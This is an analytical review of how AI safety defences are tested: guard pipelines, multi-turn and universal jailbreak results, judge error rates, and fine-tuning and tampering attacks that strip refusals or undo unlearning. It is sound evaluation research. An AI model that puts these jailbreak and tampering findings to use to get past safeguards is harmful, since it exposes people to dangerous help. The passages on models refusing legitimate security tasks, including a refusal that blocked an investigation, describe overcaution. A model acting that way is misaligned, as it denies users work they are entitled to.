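In a test with disguised requests, the tester has the original and the disguised version of each request. The target model receives the disguised version, while the judge needs the original to decide whether the answer gives the attacker what he wanted. A guard in a deployed pipeline receives only what the attacker sends. If the test software also gives the guard the original, the guard has information that an operator could get only by defeating the disguise.

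The mistake is easy to make. The software that Zhang and colleagues started from stored one prompt for each example and used it for every stage of the defence, so it could not record that the attacker's text differed from the original. They then examined four other sets of test software and a widely used test set. The test set stored the two versions side by side without marking which was which. They could not show that any published result was inflated in this way, so they have evidence of a risk in how people build tests, but not of a widespread error.

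WildGuard lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the original. Three of the four reductions in the first case were too large to attribute to chance.

ECSO, a different kind of defence, has the target model check its own answer and, if the answer seems harmful, write a new one using a description of the image instead of the image. When ECSO had the original request, it reduced attack success by 8 to 38 points. When it had only the disguised request, the changes ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none was distinguishable from chance.

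The researchers had predicted that giving ECSO the original request would help mainly at the step where it judges whether the answer is harmful. They tested this by giving the original request to one step at a time, and the prediction failed. In the two combinations with the largest overall effect, giving it to the step that writes the new answer reduced attack success by 18 and 26 points, while giving it to the judging step made no detectable difference. The original request had replaced the disguised one in the prompt that the model finally answered, so the test no longer measured a response to the attack.

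A third defence paraphrases the request several times and chooses among the model's answers by majority vote. For one type of disguise, it cut attack success on InternVL3 from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever version of the request its internal judge read. The protection came from the paraphrasing, which was always based on the attacker's text.

### What a report should contain

These results suggest a minimum set of figures for any test of a guarded model.

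- The attack success rate without the guard, for the same requests in the same form. Pixtral's rate was 45% for text and 60% for images, so a single figure for both would misstate the guard's effect. The same applies to harmless requests. With no defence at all, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20% of harmless requests sent as text and 79% when an unrelated picture accompanied them, and a tester without that comparison could easily have blamed a guard for the difference.
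- The number of blocks and the number of target-model refusals, alongside the number of harmful answers. Some replies refuse and then give harmful content anyway, and others do neither, so these need their own counts. In one of the InternVL3 tests, 28 requests ended in a block, 21 in a plain refusal, 13 in a refusal with harmful content, 35 in a harmful answer and 3 in none of these. The attack success rate was therefore 48%, and subtracting blocks and refusals from 100 would have missed 13 of the successes.
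- The share of harmless traffic that the guard blocks, for both ordinary and difficult requests. WildGuard's perfect score on harmful text looks less attractive beside its 13 blocks per 100 ordinary requests, against one for Llama Guard 3. A service with mostly innocent users might well prefer Llama Guard 3 despite its nine harmful answers.
- What each guard read, including whether it received images and whether it saw the attacker's text or the original, together with the threshold that the tester used.
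- How many attempts the attacker had for each request, what he could see and change, whether he adapted to the defence, and what the attack cost.

Neither study provides all of this. McKenzie and colleagues report results without a guard, the number of attempts and the resources needed to adapt the attack, but their main results don't separate the guard's blocks from Qwen3's refusals. Zhang and colleagues separate the two but didn't test adaptive attacks, so their figures for GuardReasoner-VL don't show how well it would perform against an attacker who studied its mistakes.

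The choice of judge also affects the measured attack success rate. When Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same replies, the judges agreed on which condition was safer, but the attack success rates based on their scores differed by a factor of two to four.

An operator can publish these counts and still follow McKenzie's advice to hide which component refused. For example, it can report that a guard produced 28 of 62 refusals in a test and still give every user the same refusal message.

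## Comparing how released models respond to harmful requests

Many red-teaming studies send the same harmful requests to several models and compare how often each one answers. The models can differ in their refusal training, guards and capabilities. The studies also differ in how they word the requests and what they count as harmful, so a single model's answer rate can vary widely from study to study.

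### One message or a whole conversation

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells AI security software. They used Cisco's own testing product and recommended the kind of protection that Cisco sells.

The researchers had black-box access to each model and sent it 1,024 single messages, drawn at random from a private collection. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, play the attacker in conversations of about five to ten turns. It pursued 96 harmful aims using five general strategies and adapted its messages to the replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had achieved its aim.

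| Model | Success with one message | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average rose from 13.11% to 64.21%. The report describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its own figures show increases of 1.7 to 8.5 times.

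Chang and colleagues conclude that the models can't maintain their safeguards over a long exchange. That may be true, but a conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. If each turn succeeded 13.11% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker would succeed in about 50% of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.8689⁵) and 75% of ten-turn ones. The measured average lies between these figures. A tester could separate the two effects by comparing ten-turn conversations with sets of ten unconnected messages that pursue the same aim.

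Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge is also a weakness. If it misclassifies vague answers as harmful, it may stop at a vague answer as the attacker and then count that answer as a success as the judge. The report warns of errors in both directions but doesn't estimate how common they are. It also gives a total of 499 conversations "across all models", which is ambiguous. Five strategies for each of 96 aims make 480 conversations, so 499 is probably the number for each model. If it is the total for all eight models, each had only about 62 conversations, and a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 12 points instead of 4.

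The report attributes Gemma's low rate in conversations to Google's emphasis on safety. But Gemma did worse than average on single messages, and the version tested has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model. It may have been too weak to follow a long conversation to a harmful result. Testing a larger Gemma model would help decide between these explanations, and the researchers suggest comparing different sizes from the same family.

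### A guard tested as a chatbot

In 2026 Cisco ran similar tests on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and on gpt-oss-safeguard, the guards that OpenAI made from them.

| Model | Success with one message | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

In both tests, each guard did worse overall than the chat model of the same size, although Cisco says the guards improved security inconsistently. The four conversation rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 98 (60, 78, 77 and 90), so Cisco probably held 98 conversations with each model. If so, the larger guard and the smaller chat model differ by one conversation, but the larger chat model's lead over the other three is probably not due to chance.

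According to Cisco, OpenAI offers the gpt-oss-safeguard models for filtering requests and replies and for labelling content. OpenAI doesn't intend them for chat and recommends the original gpt-oss models for that. A guard in a pipeline fails if, for example, it labels a request for malware as allowed. Cisco instead tested whether the guard would write the malware.

Cisco tested the guards this way because anyone can download them and run them as chatbots. The results are a good reason not to, but they don't measure how well the guards classify text. In *TRACE*, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b classified requests fairly well, even though it did worst of the four models in Cisco's tests.

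Cisco's two studies also report different results for gpt-oss-20b. Attacks on it succeeded in 6.35% of single messages and 39.66% of conversations in the 2025 study, but 14.17% and 79.59% in the 2026 study. The 2026 conversation rate is almost identical to DeepSeek v3.1's in the 2025 study. Cisco doesn't explain the change, which is larger than many of the differences between models in either table. Readers can therefore compare models only within each study.

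### Bare models and guarded services

Suppose two models each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests. One is a closed service, and its guard blocks 15 of the 20 requests the model would have answered. The tester runs the other from downloaded weights without a guard. The attack success rates are 5% and 20%, although their refusal training worked equally well.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, on its own servers without guards. It tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, with the companies' guards switched on. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

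None of the Chinese models had a guard, so the differences between them reflect the models themselves. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models could come from refusal training, guards or both.

CAISI chose this set-up because it matches how people would use the models. Someone who subscribes to Claude gets Anthropic's guards, while someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets none. The comparison therefore helps estimate how easily a person could get a harmful answer from each model, but it can't show whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse. CAISI could have investigated that, because it used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without guards for the capability tests in the same assessment.

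CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek offers better evidence about the models themselves. TechRepublic reports that, with public jailbreaks, three DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests and US models with 5% to 12%. The US models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss. If the US range includes gpt-oss, as TechRepublic implies, provider-run guards can't explain the whole gap. TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights, but this can't be true of the three closed models.

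CAISI (2026) has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only for capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the US models with their guards off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attack a simulated company network. The assessment gives no refusal results for the US models, so it doesn't show whether their training alone would have stopped them.

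CAISI doesn't sell security products, but it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and these reports compare Chinese models with American ones. Anthropic has a more direct interest, because it competes with the developers of open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. A comparison based only on plain requests would have missed almost all of this difference, because the unaltered GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

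A tester could look for the source of such a gap by running every model without guards, and then with the same guard in front of each. If the gap appeared in the first test, the models themselves would be the cause. The companies' guards would be the likely cause if the gap appeared only when the models were used through their public services.

### Stated and unstated purposes

The wording of a request can matter as much as which model receives it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of cyber task. One was a set of 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI sent these first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times.

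In the other test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks, with up to 300 messages for each. It received a flawed version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and had to write the most powerful exploit it could. It never refused. Security researchers write exploits for legitimate reasons, and these tasks named no victim. The two results therefore suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on stated intentions than on what it's asked to produce.

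This distinction helps to explain why SaferAI, a nonprofit, judged the same model more harshly. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those useful for both harmful and legitimate purposes), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. The cyber result agrees with CAISI's results on exploit tasks, but not with its results on openly malicious requests. On biology, CAISI found GLM-5.2 more cautious than other Chinese models, so the two organisations probably asked different kinds of question.

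SaferAI also tried the cyber tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 but couldn't finish the test because the model refused so consistently. Refusing is a good response to an attacker, but it also denies help to security teams with the same task.

The choice of comparison models also affects GLM-5.2's standing. The security vendor F5 publishes an index that gives higher scores to models that better resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In July 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, well below Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 (73.80), Qwen3.5 (81.13) and Claude Sonnet 5 (93.08). But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. These findings are compatible because CAISI's safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, not with Qwen3.5 or MiMo-V2.5.

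### What counts as a harmful answer

In September 2026, Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, companies and governments, sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The prompts, each a single message written by a person, covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted a reply as a violation if it was "offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on".

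The worst model, an open-weight release, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Scale doesn't name the models in these results or separate the effect of guards from that of refusal training, so the 44% doesn't measure open-weight models in general. The closed models also differ a great deal. If one was close to 16%, it produced at least 15 times as many violations as either of the two best.

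Oathout and colleagues also describe a more detailed grading method with two separate scores. Graders first score what the user asked for, reading only the prompt, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious and a harmless reply can do the reverse. They then score how much the reply helped by asking what the user would still need to cause harm. For example, a user who gets working code only has to choose a target, while one who gets an explanation must also write the code.

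The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. Suppose one user asks for help checking his own code for weaknesses, another asks for help breaking into a named company's systems, and the model gives both the same working scanner. Under Scale's rules, the first reply is a medium failure and the second is a critical one. If the model had only described a method, its reply to the first user would probably have been acceptable, but its reply to the second would still have been a failure.

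Suppose that 70 of 100 users ask about their own code and 30 name a target, and the model gives all 100 the scanner. For the same 100 replies, a study that counts every failure reports a rate of 100%, and one that counts only critical failures reports 30%. A judge given only the replies can't distinguish the two groups, so it reports either 0% or 100%.

Scale's headline figures come from the simpler rule, so they don't show how many of the roughly 810 violations were critical. They also come from single messages, although Oathout and colleagues advise testing models as agents that write and run code, because attackers use them that way. GLM-5.2 wrote exploits when acting as an agent, which supports that advice.

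The figures also don't show whether the safest models refuse too much, since a model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too, and they write each topic in four versions to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. CBS News reported a case in which such refusals blocked an investigation by Hugging Face.

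CAISI splits the score differently, into how often a model complies and how much relevant detail its replies contain. It found that the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's replies. Suppose a model answers one of ten plain requests and includes 80% of the relevant details, but with a jailbreak it answers three and includes only 20% in each. The attack success rate triples, while the total relevant detail falls by a quarter.

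CAISI says its biology test doesn't check whether the relevant details in an answer are accurate, so a convincing but useless answer could score as highly as a correct one.

### How much closed services differ

Leading closed models can score similarly on ordinary safety tests. *A Safety Report* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives average safe rates of 91.59% for GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Gemini 3 Pro. When FAR.AI tested later models from the same companies with jailbreaks, it found a far larger difference.

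*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested flagship models from four companies through their public interfaces, so each result reflects any guards the company uses as well as the model itself. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more combinations.

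The full test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Because it would have cost too much to try every jailbreak on every request, the researchers first tried each one on a small sample and continued only with those that did well. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

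| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had none. Keeping a model's weights private therefore doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. A study that compared open models with Grok 4.5 as the only closed model would reach a very different conclusion from one that compared them only with Claude Fable 5.

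A universal jailbreak could still exist despite the zeros. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true share of successful combinations could be as high as about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so that share would mean 300,000 jailbreaks. The test also leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The leaderboard therefore gives strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are easy to attack, but much weaker evidence that the other two are hard to attack.

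### When the judge is wrong

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a success. Team members then labelled 600 attempts by hand. The automatic judge matched the final human labels in 89.0% of cases. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

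Errors like these change the attack success rate in a predictable way. If *s* is the true success rate, *m* is the share of real successes that the judge misses, and *f* is the share of failures that it counts as successes, then

measured rate = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

A jailbreak with a true success rate of 90% would have a measured rate of 0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023, or 69%, which is below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If the judge's error rates were the same for every jailbreak, only those with a true success rate above 98% would count as universal.

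The errors are clearly more uneven than that. In biology the judge missed 33% of real successes, so by this formula even a perfect jailbreak would reach only 67%. Yet the expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Grok 4.5. The judge probably detects the most complete answers more reliably than borderline ones. Still, because misses far outnumber false alarms, FAR.AI has probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini.

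A judge's false positives matter more when a model is very safe. A judge that wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attacks as successes would give a perfectly safe model an attack success rate of 2.3%. Scale reported rates under 1% for the two best models, so its judge's false positive rate must be below 2.3%, at least on those models' replies. When a study reports a low attack success rate, readers need the judge's false positive rate to know whether the few recorded successes are real. The share of successes the judge misses matters more when the attack success rate is high.

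### New versions

These results apply only to the versions tested, and a new release can be better in one area and worse in another. The expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in each of the other four areas.

A new version may also give fewer harmful answers without refusing more often. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have recently released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. A judge that only checks for refusals would miss this change.

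## Tests that change the weights

Most of the tests so far used each model as its developer published it. Tampering tests alter the model first.

### What tampering adds to prompt tests

A prompt test finds only the failures that its prompts trigger. Even if 1,000 jailbreaks fail, the next one may work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour a prompt test finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Che, Casper and colleagues suggest testing models by tampering with them, much as engineers design buildings to bear loads several times heavier than they will normally carry.

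Fine-tuning, the most common method, adjusts either all of a model's weights or a small set of added ones. Testers can also change the model's internal activations so that it processes a request differently.

Che and colleagues tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. Fine-tuning recovered more of that knowledge than the best prompts did, and the tampering attacks used less compute than the leading prompt attacks. The success of some tampering attacks also correlated with the success of prompt attacks not used in the models' training, so tampering may give some warning of jailbreaks not yet invented. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in success across the attacks, so a tester could probably learn most of what matters from a few attacks of different types.

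Tampering usually gives a closer estimate of the most an attacker could extract. Tse and colleagues call this a tighter upper bound, but no test can prove an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. In Che's results for the original Llama model, however, the model answered 75% of biology questions correctly under the best prompt attack and 71% under the best tampering attack.

Few developers seem to run these tests. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures do not suggest that developers of open-weight models comprehensively evaluate the risks their models pose once someone removes the safeguards. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before its release is an exception.

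### Losing refusals and gaining ability

Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 95 of the 100. If it refuses none after fine-tuning and gets 60 right, it has gained no knowledge. If the tester had trained it on specialist texts and it then got 75 right, it would have gained ability as well. Clumsy training might instead damage the model, so that it attempts all 100 questions and gets 20 right. A judge that checks only for refusals would give all three altered models the same score.

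*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering. It measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a reply complies, gives specifics and sounds convincing. To try to exclude damaged models, it also gave each altered model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and counted an attack only if the exam score fell by no more than a tenth of its original value, for example from 50% to 45%.

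Without this limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing would score about 10%, since most of the questions have ten options. That version would comply with almost any request, but its advice would be of very little use.

A model's ability affects its harmfulness score even when refusal rates are similar. After tampering, Llama 3 models with chat and safety training scored higher than the base models, which lack it. Both refused about equally often, but the chat models seemed to write better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the base models scored higher, partly because the chat models still refused more. Testers can therefore tell what the tampering changed only if they measure refusals and answer quality separately.

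*TamperBench* limits how far a model's exam scores can fall, but a model can keep its general ability and still know nothing useful about making a weapon. The benchmark therefore tests whether refusals survive in a working model, but not whether the model has become more dangerous than its existing knowledge allowed. The studies of unlearning and data filtering measure hazardous knowledge directly.

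### How little training weakens refusals

Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. GPT-3.5 is a closed model, so the finding applies to any closed model that customers can fine-tune, as well as to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse. Ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers include few refusals, so training on them may teach a model to answer whatever it is asked.

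The newer models in *TamperBench* are no more resistant. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's general ability. The highest scores for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without added defences were between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced similar average scores across the models, from 0.76 to 0.84. Editing internal representations and harmless fine-tuning had milder effects on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

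These are the highest scores from 40 settings, so they will be slightly too high because each measurement is imperfect. The procedure is still realistic, because an attacker would also keep the best of several attempts.

Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Larger models require more expensive hardware, so fewer people can alter them. But Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and republish the model for ordinary users to download.

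A model can score high after tampering even if the attack removed little. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, but it had already scored 0.64 beforehand.

### Guards after harmless training

Operators may fine-tune guards too, for instance to help a hospital's guard handle medical language. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), a different team from *TamperBench*'s, tested how harmless training affects three guards. They trained each guard on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave it 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that indicate refusal or compliance.

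| Guard | Refused, before | Refused, after | Neither refused nor complied, before | Neither, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

The paper concludes that training on harmless data degraded all three guards, and that the drop of 85 percentage points in Granite Guardian's refusal rate exceeds the roughly 55 points that Qi and colleagues found in general-purpose models. But Llama Guard's refusal rate rose, from 1 prompt in 20 to 3 in 20. WildGuard's fell from 7 in 20 to 1 in 20, which is barely statistically significant.

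The measure also works poorly for guards, because a search for refusal words can easily miss their labels. That probably explains why the unaltered Llama Guard appeared to refuse only 5% of harmful prompts, far below its recall in other tests. The paper doesn't report recall or false positive rates for the guards' labels, which an operator would need.

Granite Guardian's collapse is too large to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. Before training, the guard's activations clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Afterwards, both the measured separation and the similarity between the old and new activations were exactly zero. The researchers take this to mean the training erased the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. But a model that had stopped working altogether, or a fault in the measuring software, could also produce exact zeros.

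The evidence for WildGuard is firmer. In a larger test on four public prompt sets, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The percentages fit 36 and 67 successes in 392 prompts, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Llama Guard, the judge, appears to have scored WildGuard's replies. If so, the test resembles Cisco's test of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, and doesn't show how many harmful requests WildGuard would let into a pipeline.

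Alpaca is also an odd choice for specializing a guard. Its examples teach a model to follow instructions, whereas a hospital would more sensibly train its guard on correctly labeled medical requests. The experiment is a good reason to avoid careless fine-tuning, but it may overstate the damage a guard would suffer if the fine-tuning were done carefully.

As a remedy, the researchers penalized changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts while the guard trained on the new data. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after training, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below its original level. A simpler precaution is to repeat the guard's recall and false positive tests after every update, which would reveal a collapse like Granite Guardian's before it affected users.

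### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have to build any defence against tampering into the model before its release. One approach is to repeatedly simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced such a method, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand the paper's red-teaming.

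Later tests found that TAR gave some resistance to tampering but greatly reduced the model's general ability. In *TamperBench*, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case harmfulness score of about 0.76 after tampering, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. Before any tampering, it scored only about 18% on the MMLU-Pro exam, while the ordinary version scored about 45%. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Che and colleagues used TAR to suppress biology knowledge and found that their model often had trouble writing fluently.

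Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from damage to the model, because a model that writes badly will also write less convincing instructions for causing harm. To test this, a tester could degrade an undefended model until it also scored 18%, then tamper with both models. If they reached the same harmfulness score, the damage would explain all of TAR's apparent resistance.

*TamperBench* also applied seven defences to each of three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. That is slightly worse than guessing, so many of the replies were probably not usable answers. Even so, malicious tampering brought the average harmfulness score to at least 0.70. Four other defences left this score within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

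A defence that fails against attackers may still help a business that wants to adapt a model without accidentally weakening its refusals. CRL, which trains a model to process harmful requests differently from harmless ones, made no difference to the average score under malicious attack. But after harmless fine-tuning, the published CRL version of Llama scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version, and it kept its exam score.

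### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge while keeping the rest. The developer uses two sets of text, one on the hazardous subject and one on other subjects. Training disrupts the model's processing of the first set and preserves its processing of the second.

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that can be used for good or harm. The questions are a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and random guessing gets 25% of them right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the methods, along with a separate score for conversation and writing.

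| Version of the model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering restored nearly all of the knowledge lost to representation rerouting, although the method looked almost perfect when tested with prompts alone. In those tests, the model scored within three points of guessing and still wrote well. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods in 16 steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

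They rank the methods by how much hazardous knowledge each removed, minus the general ability it cost:

unlearning score = [(*B* − *B′*) − (*U* − *U′*)] / (*B* − 0.25)

*B* and *B′* are the shares of biology questions that the model answers correctly before and after unlearning, and *U* and *U′* are its average scores for general ability, also on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect method would score 1. For representation rerouting, *B* fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and *U* from about 0.65 to 0.64, which gives a score of (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR removed nearly as much knowledge but lowered *U* to 0.27, so it scored only 0.09. The formula leaves out tampering, so representation rerouting and ELM score near the top even though an attacker can almost completely reverse their effects.

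The speed of the recovery suggests that the knowledge never left the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them. In their own experiments, they applied circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) to a model and then trained it further on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopedia articles. The model's score on hazardous biology soon recovered. It could hardly have learned the answers from text that was not about biology, so it must have kept them.

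Tse and colleagues cite similar failures, including one in which training on ten unrelated examples broke a leading unlearning method. They add that even complete unlearning might not be enough for a model that learns well from its prompt, because a user can put the missing information in the prompt.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can avoid leaving hidden knowledge in a model by never training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with hazardous biology filtered out.

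Both filters used a list of keywords that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. At least two of these keywords appeared in 8.42% of the documents for the main phase of training. The stronger filter discarded every document with two or more keywords. The weaker one did the same in the main phase, but in the short final phase it sent these documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. This cut the share of documents discarded in the final phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

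Always picking the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

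In the main tampering test, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the same biology documents that had supplied the keywords. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas earlier work had undone other defences within several hundred steps. Training on WikiText, which had quickly revived the knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, did not revive it in the filtered models.

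The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, but these abilities are unrelated to the filtered subject. A vaccine researcher would want to know how much legitimate virology was lost along with the hazardous material, and O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. The filtering must also happen before training, so a developer who wants to filter the data for a finished model must train it again from the beginning.

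The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect finding good training text to be harder. The whole WMDP project, including its test questions, cost over $200,000, and they think collecting suitable text might cost an attacker tens of thousands. A well-funded group could afford that, but it would stop many individuals unless someone else collected and shared the text.

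### What filtering can't prevent

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such material.

Circuit breaking partly filled this gap, because it stopped models from using hazardous biology information even when the prompt contained the answer. The two methods therefore work well together against a user who only writes prompts. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

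The researchers argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can give it a search tool could do the search themselves. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long technical task, where a novice may have all the documents and still need help understanding and combining them.

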